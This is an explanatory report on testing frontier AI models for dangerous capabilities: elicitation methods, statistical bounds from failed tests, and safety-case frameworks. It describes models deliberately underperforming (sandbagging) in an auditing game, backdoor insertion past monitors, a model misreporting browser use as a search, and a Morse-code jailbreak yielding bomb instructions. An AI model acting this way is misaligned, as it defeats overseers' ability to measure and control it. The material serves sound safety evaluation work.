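| Method B | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

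Method A produces plausible swearing but almost no quoted speech, so its main problem is coverage. Method B produces both of these common kinds of text, but half its output is gibberish that the original model rarely writes.

For each behaviour, Xun and colleagues built two steering vectors from contrasting responses. For each task, they chose among 96 combinations of vector, layer and strength. Steering passed the 10% rule in all three repetitions on 12 tasks and in none on the other nine. It always passed for swearing, em dashes, Chinese characters and repeated words, but always failed for goblins, mentions of ChatGPT and phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y". The same division held when they extended the test to 108 pairs of questions and behaviours.

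Rarity doesn't explain which behaviours steering missed. To pass the rarest swearing task, steering had to make swearing more than 5,600 times as common. Yet it failed even the easiest "it's not X, it's Y" task, where the model already used such a phrase in about one in 158 responses and a 16-fold increase would have been enough. It also isn't obvious which behaviours should be hard to elicit, since mentioning goblins seems no more complicated than swearing.

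Even the successes were limited. Steering passed a swearing task about the meaning of "get sandbagged", but its coverage and realism errors were 50.0 and 47.3, and the sample the researchers show is mostly invented words with some swearing mixed in. This output is enough to pass a test that only checks for a swear word, but similar output would be useless if the task were to write a working program.

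Fine-tuning on the model's own rare examples came much closer to its natural behaviour, with errors of 3.1 and 4.3 on the same task. But it took about 3.7 million model runs, most of them to find those examples by ordinary sampling, whereas steering took about 33,000. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a behaviour exists might do all that sampling and find nothing to train on.

Instructions can also fail to elicit a behaviour that the model shows without being asked. In an additional test with longer responses, the model directly encouraged suicide in about one of 4,500 replies to a question about how to excel in life. Explicitly instructing the model to encourage suicide failed the 10% rule in every run, possibly because the instruction triggered the model's safety training.

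### Stopping too soon

A method can also miss an ability because the attempt ends too early. Researchers can detect this kind of miss without knowing in advance everything the model can do, because a longer attempt that succeeds shows that the ability was there.

Kang, Gwon and Park tested this in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) using ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws. Each task has 16 capabilities, and a grading program verifies which ones the model achieves. The researchers allowed two open models up to 2,000 turns (model responses) per attempt. Left to itself, each model usually declared that it was finished or could get no further long before it had used all its turns. On the full set of 41 tasks, such declarations ended 96.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's attempts and 92.7% of MiMo V2.6 Pro's.

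The researchers then asked the models to continue whenever they stopped, and summarized the history when it became too long. In a third version, called SCoRe, they also restarted a model from a summary when it stopped repeatedly, and if it claimed that something was impossible, they recorded the claim as unproven. The scores below are the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model achieved in at least one of three attempts, on 21 tasks that a stronger model had fully solved.

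| Model | Own stopping rule | Continued with summaries | SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.3% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 32.4% | 53.3% | 67.0% |

With their own stopping rules, both models scored slightly less than half of what they reached with SCoRe. Their full ability may be higher, so the ordinary test could have found an even smaller share of it. Raising the turn limit alone would have done little to reveal the problem, because the models weren't using the turns they already had.

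Models were also unreliable when they judged a task impossible. When the models continued with ordinary summaries, DeepSeek later achieved 10.6% of the capabilities it had judged impossible earlier in the same attempt, and MiMo achieved 13.7%. In comparable attempts without such a judgement, the figures were 21.8% and 28.7%. The judgements were therefore some evidence that a model would fail, but an evaluator shouldn't treat them as proof. They may also have contributed to failure, since models tended to stop sooner after a restart if their summary included one.

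Continuing for more turns has diminishing returns. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Its gains from continuing were also smaller on the 20 tasks that the stronger model had not fully solved.

The test setup can hide an ability even when the model keeps trying. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar puzzle environments without telling them the rules or the goal. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. An adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The adapted setup also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

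The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar difference. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 100% with an adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The difference was larger for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which kept it. The official score was thus about a fifth of OpenAI's, whereas for GPT-6 Astra it was 63% of the score in the adapted setup. François Chollet, the benchmark's co-founder, accepts general settings available to all users, but not setups that contain knowledge of the benchmark, which could supply part of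 the solution.

### Which detection rates carry over

A detection rate seems to carry over best when the new target is the same kind of behaviour. In PosteriorBench, whether steering worked for a behaviour hardly depended on the question or on how rare the behaviour was. Limited evidence suggests that this extends to larger models. On Gemma 4 31B, steering did better than a plain instruction for Chinese characters and em dashes, and it had also worked for both on the small model.

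The average over behaviours is much less useful. Steering passed 12 of 21 tasks (57%), but each of the seven behaviours had three tasks, and all three always had the same result, so this is effectively four successes in seven trials. Even if the seven were a random sample of all behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 18% to 90%. A failure to elicit a behaviour would be strong evidence of its absence if the true rate were 90%, but very weak evidence if it were 18%.

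Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject that had not been locked was not very effective, and training Oak on other tasks did not recover its hacking ability. Evaluators can therefore trust fine-tuning more when it uses demonstrations of the target capability. For a dangerous task, such demonstrations may not exist or may be too risky to produce.

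Detection rates for prompts and examples carry over poorly from one model to another, as the opposite results for Qwen3 and Mistral show. Each new model therefore needs its own positive controls, and even then the model may hide the target differently from the controls. If no measured target resembles the new one, treating the detection rate as unknown is safer than using a benchmark average.

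## How can results be extended to dangerous tasks that were not tested?

Evaluators often can't test a dangerous task directly, because a realistic trial could cause the harm they want to prevent or take months to set up. Instead, they test a safer or simpler task and use the results to estimate how the model would do on the real one.

### Four steps from a risk to an estimate

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps, and coverage matters at every step. One of its examples is a model that writes code for its developer and might insert backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let someone break in later.

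1. Evaluators choose a risk measure, such as the number of backdoors the model inserts per month. Harms that this number leaves out, such as leaking customer data, stay outside the evaluation.
2. They build a proxy task, for instance programming problems in which the model has to insert a backdoor without a monitor noticing. The problems cover only the kinds of code and attack that the evaluators thought of.
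3. They elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task. A red team prompts the model to carry out promising attacks, and gaps in its prompts or examples can hide what the model can do.
4. They extrapolate to the risk measure by estimating how many backdoors would get through in real use. This works only if the tested problems resemble the real ones.

Later steps can't make up for a gap in an earlier one. If all the problems are about websites, even perfect elicitation won't show whether the model can hide a backdoor in a database.

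The dangerous task must also require the ability that the proxy task tests. *Declare and Justify* points out that failure at the proxy is a strong argument for safety only if the model has no other way to cause the harm. For example, a model that fails a test of writing malicious software might still get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

### What people could bring out and what new inputs could unlock

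Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, evaluators estimate the most a person could get the model to do by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. In generalization-bounding elicitation, they estimate what the model might do if something in normal use triggers behaviour that the tests did not, even if no user is trying to cause harm.

For the first purpose, the red team has to be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. They couldn't match everyone who works on improving open models. But lone attackers would mostly rely on published methods, which the red team can also use, so a developer can repeat the evaluation as those methods improve. This requires the developer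 to keep control of the weights, because if someone has already copied them, a later test may reveal a danger that the developer can no longer contain.

For the second purpose, evaluators have no human attacker to compare the model with, so they test a version of the model that they have trained or prompted to perform the dangerous task as well as it can. They have to argue that the real model won't do better than this version in any situation it meets. An example library makes this hard to argue, because real use may supply an example that the library lacks. For instance, a model might find a detailed account of an attack while searching a company's files.

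Testing only a few tasks weakens the argument further. In Redwood Research's example, a developer collects ten dangerous tasks, such as colluding with another model or fooling a probe (a detector that looks for harmful behaviour in a model's activations). The developer randomly picks five tasks for fine-tuning and keeps the other five for the test. Collusion is one of the test tasks, and the model does badly at it. Fine-tuning may well have removed any underperformance that also affected the first five tasks. But if the model deliberately underperforms only on collusion, the fine-tuning did not train against that.

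Random selection is a good safeguard only against widespread underperformance. If the model underperforms on k of the ten tasks, the probability that none of them is in the training half is

C(10 − k, 5) / C(10, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b tasks from a. The result is 50% for one task, 22% for two and 8% for three. Collecting 20 tasks and splitting them ten and ten would still leave a 50% chance of missing underperformance that affects a single task.

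Even if some affected tasks are in the training half, the improvement may not carry over to the others. In the UK institute's auditing game, training on other tasks weakened Cedar's sandbagging on hacking exercises but not Oak's. Developers sometimes make the two halves different on purpose, so that fine-tuning doesn't simply teach the model the skill they want to test. But the more the halves differ, the more likely a model is to underperform only in the second.

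### What 20 failures can show

Suppose evaluators draw 20 tasks at random from a large collection of dangerous tasks, try each once, and the model fails them all. If the model can do a share p of the collection, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound U is the share at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − U)²⁰ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If the model could do more than about 14% of the tasks under that setup, it would fail 20 in a row less than 5% of the time. In a collection of 500 tasks, 14% is 70 tasks, and one of them might be enough to cause serious harm. Medicine has a well-known warning against treating zero events as zero risk, which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

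*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many error-free results would justify trusting software to read financial documents. The table shows how slowly the bound falls.

| Randomly drawn tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

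If success varies between attempts, the bound applies to the average success rate over the collection. An average of 10% could mean that the model always succeeds at a tenth of the tasks, or that it succeeds at every task one time in ten. In the second case, someone who can try repeatedly could eventually complete any of the tasks.

To infer safety from a test, Kaur requires a large enough sample, test inputs that represent those the model will receive in use, and a result that holds beyond the items tested. If evaluators drew their 20 tasks from a collection about attacking websites, the 14% bound doesn't apply to attacks on power stations. In practice, evaluators rarely draw tasks at random, because they have to build each one and tend to build those that are feasible.

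The bound also doesn't account for better elicitation. If the method detects half of the tasks that the model can do, the 14% bound on observed success becomes a 28% bound on the share of tasks that the model can do. If it detects 14% or less, the bound doesn't rule out that the model can do every task.

Repeating one task 20 times gives a 14% bound on the success rate at that task alone. For the collection as a whole, the 20 attempts count as only one sampled task, which gives a bound of 95%. Testing 20 similar tasks gives a bound between these two. If the tasks come in four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they count as about 6.7 independent tasks under the formula Kaur uses for related trials, and the bound is roughly 36%.

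### Abilities that should appear first

Evaluators can test for precursors instead of sampling dangerous tasks. Precursors are abilities that a model should acquire before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model will probably be able to write ordinary programs before it can write complicated programs with a hidden backdoor. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes that training can safely continue until the next test.

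*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how testing for a precursor can fail to warn of a dangerous ability. The dangerous ability may appear too soon after the precursor. Suppose a developer tests a model after 2, 4 and 8 units of training, and the precursor appears at 3 units. The test at 4 gives a warning if the dangerous ability appears at 5, but comes too late if it appears at 3.5. The two abilities may also arise together because both depend on some third factor, or the model may develop the dangerous one in a way that doesn't require the precursor.

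Better elicitation can also close the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability without further training. The tools from Project Naptime, for example, raised a model's success rate from 5% to 71%, and an improvement that large could take a model past both at once. A model might also learn a missing skill during use from what is in its context.

*Declare and Justify* accepts that some abilities predictably come before others, but finds no rigorous way to show this for dangerous ones. A record of correct forecasts would help, but the paper says none existed in 2024 and warns that there may not be many generations of models to build one in.

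A related approach is to break a dangerous task into stages and combine the results. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model completes each in half of its tests. If the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack in 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of attempts. But if the same targets are easy at every stage, the figure could be as high as 50%. Even at 6%, a model with 20 independent attempts would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical bounds for tasks of this kind. It warns that the bounds depend on assumptions that audits don't check, both about the task and about the transfer from test to deployment. Changing them can substantially change the number of attempts a bound allows.

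### Scales of difficulty

Another way to extend results to untested tasks is to describe what those tasks demand. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 and above". The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of people.

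The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. On each scale, a model's ability is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. Suppose there were only four scales, a model had abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demanded 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model would probably fail, because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. To make actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program for each model that estimates the chance of success from a question's ratings.

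The score was how often the program predicted a higher chance of success on a randomly chosen question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the program's training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. The predictions remained useful for unfamiliar tasks but got worse as the questions differed more from the training data.

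On the left-out benchmarks, the score dropped by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. According to Zhou and colleagues, scores probably fell overall because the 20 benchmarks missed many combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. Both gaps matter for dangerous tasks, because a task that no tested model can do is likely to be at the hard end of several scales at once, where the predictor has the least data. The benchmarks also contained few tasks that require a model to act over many steps, and current models are far stronger than the ones in the study.

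*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried to predict how hard tasks would be for AI agents before any agent attempted them. It covered coding and seven other types of benchmark. On tasks outside the distribution used to build the predictor, predicted and actual difficulty correlated at only 0.225. Large errors can still be useful. A task that turns out much harder than predicted may be impossible or have a faulty grader, and one that turns out much easier may be familiar to the model.

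### Trends across models

Evaluators can also extrapolate from earlier models to later ones. The best-known trend uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. If a dangerous task would take an expert 40 hours, and the horizon is 10 hours and doubles every year, evaluators might expect that in two years models will complete the task about half the time.

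According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. A one-hour horizon would grow to 9 hours in two years at the slower rate and to 100 hours at the faster one. The post's forecast was that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

The rate also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across subjects, although some of these estimates rest on few benchmarks. Over two years, the horizon would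 grow by a factor of 7.8 at the shortest doubling time and 3.7 at the longest.

Converting human completion time into difficulty is another weak point. Most tasks in METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The available tasks now reach about 30 hours, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives no prior reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay the same for longer ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of programming puzzles with mathematical content, treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than constants of a model. So an evaluator can't place a biological or military task on the curve just by estimating how long it would take a person.

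### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some behaviours are so rare that a test is unlikely to include one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict them from tests in which they never occur. The method uses the elicitation probability p, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour. Two prompts may both have produced only refusals, even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

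The method uses the prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability reached or exceeded by one prompt in n. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = A · n^(−k)

They estimate A and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the top prompt in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top prompt in 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answer, yet the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 produces one at least a tenth of the time.

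Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the sampled prompts, gave predictions that were too low in 72% of cases.

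The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so they extend a result to more attempts of the same kind, not to new kinds of tasks. They don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and they were tested only up to 1,000 times the sample size. The method also needs a probability for each prompt, which is hard to measure if the task takes hundreds of steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate small elicitation probabilities directly, by sampling in the space of a model's activations. Its estimates could be used in such forecasts.

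Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts of misbehaviour rates with the rates seen after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They fixed the predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in actual use, but made the comparison for two earlier models in retrospect.

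Across the three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. However, much of the correlation may arise because some misbehaviours are consistently more common than others. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall for GPT-5.4, but the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half.

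The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

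These results concern misbehaviour frequent enough to be counted. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Old conversations may also never bring out a danger that depends on a tool the earlier model didn't have.

### Do capabilities rise together?

All these methods except the zero-success bound assume some regularity across tasks or models. The reason to expect this regularity is that models that do better on one task usually do better on others. Redwood Research describes current models' capability profiles as somewhat predictable, since the models do worse on harder problems. On this view, a model that is mediocre at ordinary programming is unlikely to be brilliant at writing malicious code.

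The opposing view is that capabilities are uneven. Zhou and colleagues note that models may solve very hard college mathematics and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. The later journal version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, reports mostly low or moderate correlations between the demands on its 18 scales, with only two above 0.8. These correlations describe questions, not models, but they mean a new task can combine demands in ways few tested tasks do.

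The correlation needed to predict one ability from another depends on how large an underestimate one is worried about. Suppose two abilities follow a bell curve across models, and a model is average at the first. If their correlation is 0.9, there is about a 1% chance that the model is more than one standard deviation above average at the second. If it is 0.6, the chance is about 11%.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) has evidence for both views. It predicted models' scores on school mathematics problems in languages left out of the analysis. Its predictions were off by only 3.2 percentage points for the average score in a new language, and by an average of 6 points for a particular model's score. But some errors were much larger. Apertus-70B, an open model, scored 23% in English, where its size and the language's features implied 75%. Language features accounted for 92% of the differences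 between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how unusually well or badly particular models did in particular languages.

Capabilities are therefore correlated enough to forecast averages, but a safety decision usually concerns one model and one task, so the average error isn't a sufficient margin. Evaluators would do better to check how often models greatly exceed their predicted scores on held-out tasks, since those are the errors that could hide a danger.

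A score far below the prediction suggests that elicitation may have failed. For example, Apertus's result in English could come from answers in the wrong format. Redwood Research applies the same idea to sandbagging. If a model holds back on only a few tasks, its scores on them will look suspiciously low compared with its other scores. If it holds back on many, training is more likely to remove the behavior. But evaluators can notice an unusually low score only if they know what score to expect, and they may not know this for an unfamiliar ability, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own activations to fool a probe.

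## When can a failed test count as ruling out a danger?

Developers who offer a failed test as evidence of safety usually make an inability argument. They claim that the model failed tests suited to the danger, that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out its best performance, and that the model is therefore unlikely to be able to cause the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument as an illustration, without claiming it would be sound.

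An inability argument forms part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, contrasts inability with two alternatives. In a control argument, the model can't cause the harm because safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause the harm but consistently behaves well. An inability argument has to hold without any safeguards, so it depends heavily on the tests.

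### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues work through the case of a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They define the risk in words, because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably.

They then split attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Tests address only the conventional attacks. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

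For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks available, who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with these probably can't help with harder ones.

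Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises as proxies for the attack. In these exercises, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the solver can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. A threshold score marks the level of the more experienced attacker, and the best way to set it is to have both less and more experienced people attempt the tasks.

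The developer also chooses whether to test the model working alone, working with hints from a supervisor, or assisting people in a controlled trial. Finally, the developer has to show that the score stays below the threshold and that neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging explains the low score.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker's skill. A modest effort may be enough for an unskilled attacker. For a sophisticated one, the developer should try prompts, tools, agent software and fine-tuning, and keep refining them on a set of development tasks until no spurious failures appear and further work brings little improvement. Independent reviewers should then read the documentation and the transcripts.

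### Where the argument depends on coverage

At five points in this argument, the developer assumes that a list is complete enough.

| List | What it has to include | How a gap can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The easiest ways to cause serious harm | Governments may keep attack methods secret, or the model may be better at a "harder" attack than at an "easier" one |
| Proxy tasks | The skills that each attack requires | Commercial pressure may favour tasks the model does badly, and separate scores may miss what skills achieve together |
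| Test setups | The ways attackers might use the model | A skilled attacker may build an agent that achieves more than a conversation with the model would |
| Elicitation methods | Whatever the attacker could use to improve performance | A state may have better training examples, and other groups may keep their improvements secret |
| Causes of a misleadingly low score | Every important cause | The template names weak elicitation and sandbagging, and assumes that there are no others |

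The template contains no evidence for the last assumption or for the assumption that the choice of tasks and the threshold are all that matters about the proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues openly mark both as unsupported.

The rule for when to stop elicitation also depends on coverage. If further work on the development tasks barely improves results, the developer has probably exhausted the method on those tasks. But the resulting prompts and examples may still work poorly on other kinds of target.

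Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds to protect against attackers with better methods or data. Suppose people with a few years of experience score 40% on the exercises, and the developer thinks better elicitation might add 15 points to the model's score. The threshold should be 25%, so a model that scores 30% doesn't pass as safe even though it is well below the human level. This margin protects against gradual improvements but may not be enough if the test setup lacks something essential. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that kept its reasoning between actions.

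The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues propose attaching probabilities as a next step. If a developer is 90% confident that each of the five lists is adequate, and gaps in them are independent, the probability that all five are adequate is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. If any list is inadequate, the failed test no longer gives the argument the support it needs, though the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

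### Documenting the elicitation effort

The UK's AI Security Institute has turned its own practice into a checklist for elicitation experiments. Researchers following it set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They check that answers haven't leaked into the material used for elicitation, and they account for differences between the tasks used to develop a method and those used to test it. They look for egregious failures and fix them, try prompting techniques that might improve performance, and record both positive and negative results.

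The checklist makes it easier to see what an evaluator did, but it can't provide a detection rate. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods are often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks.

The institute also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. A failed test can therefore support a safety claim about one attacker but not another. Suppose a model fails with every prompt the evaluators try but succeeds after fine-tuning on 300 expert demonstrations. The failed prompts may be reassuring about someone who can only prompt the model through a chat window, but not about a group that has the weights and can produce the demonstrations.

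The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. The system had the knowledge all along, but testers had apparently not tried asking in Morse code. The document calls for efficient ways to infer that a model has rare or suppressed capabilities, and for better measurement, which would reduce the need for large safety margins.

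That judgement is about testing in general, and some inability claims are stronger than others. A claim that a small model can't plan a complicated attack is much easier to support than the same claim about a leading model that already does similar work.

### What companies do when they can't rule a danger out

Anthropic's policy has a threshold called AI R&D-4, which concerns the ability to automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developer's work, similar to the argument about such risks that the policy requires for models that cross the threshold.

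Anthropic also reported in a 2024 review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It thought it unlikely that this had caused a large underestimate of the model's capabilities, and it began tracking such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation.

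The same review found that the evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the safety buffer mentioned in the earlier policy, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. Even a correctly measured buffer might have been too small, because if its scale is comparable to training compute, the five- to twentyfold gains from elicitation mentioned earlier could exceed it.

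The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer relies mainly on fixed tests. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong overall argument for safety. For sabotage by a misaligned model, that argument may at first rely heavily on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should rely more on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's tendencies. Anthropic also commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

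This approach can adapt to new evidence, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know in advance which result would change a decision. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company doesn't promise to follow alone.

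OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

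In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that the company paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and moved development into isolated environments. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra before release. Unlike the failures discussed so far, Astra's results were too good to support an inability argument, and OpenAI took precautions without waiting for proof that the model had the capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face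 breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then began revising the framework.

Such frameworks increasingly matter in law. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, according to SaferAI's assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the requirements in California and the European Union.

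SaferAI's assessment scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is a coverage problem at the start of the inability argument. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores are based on written commitments from before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and a company's actual testing may be better or worse than its framework.

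### How to treat an unresolved failure

A developer who treats every unresolved failure as a sign of possible danger needs a rule for when a failure counts as resolved. The main argument for this policy is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and by the time someone has demonstrated one it may be too late to prevent harm. But elicitation has no natural end point, so without such a rule every model would remain under suspicion, including models too weak to write a working program, and the policy would not help anyone decide which models need the most attention.

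Goemans and colleagues' template provides such a rule. A developer can accept a failed test if the elicitation was strong, the threshold was conservative and the review was independent. This rule lets clearly incapable models through at modest cost and gives developers a reason to improve their tests. But thorough elicitation can still miss a capability. In the UK institute's auditing game, the blue team cleared one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, although it knew that some of the models might be hiding abilities.

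The remaining option is to assume that the model may be capable and rely on safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that the others still help if one fails. The company trains its leading models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

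Developers who rely on safeguards don't need to prove that a capability is absent, but they face a similar problem when they test the safeguards. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated environments. Their failure is reassuring only to the extent that they would have found a way out if one existed. The company could measure this with a positive control, by leaving a known weakness in a test environment and checking whether the models find it.

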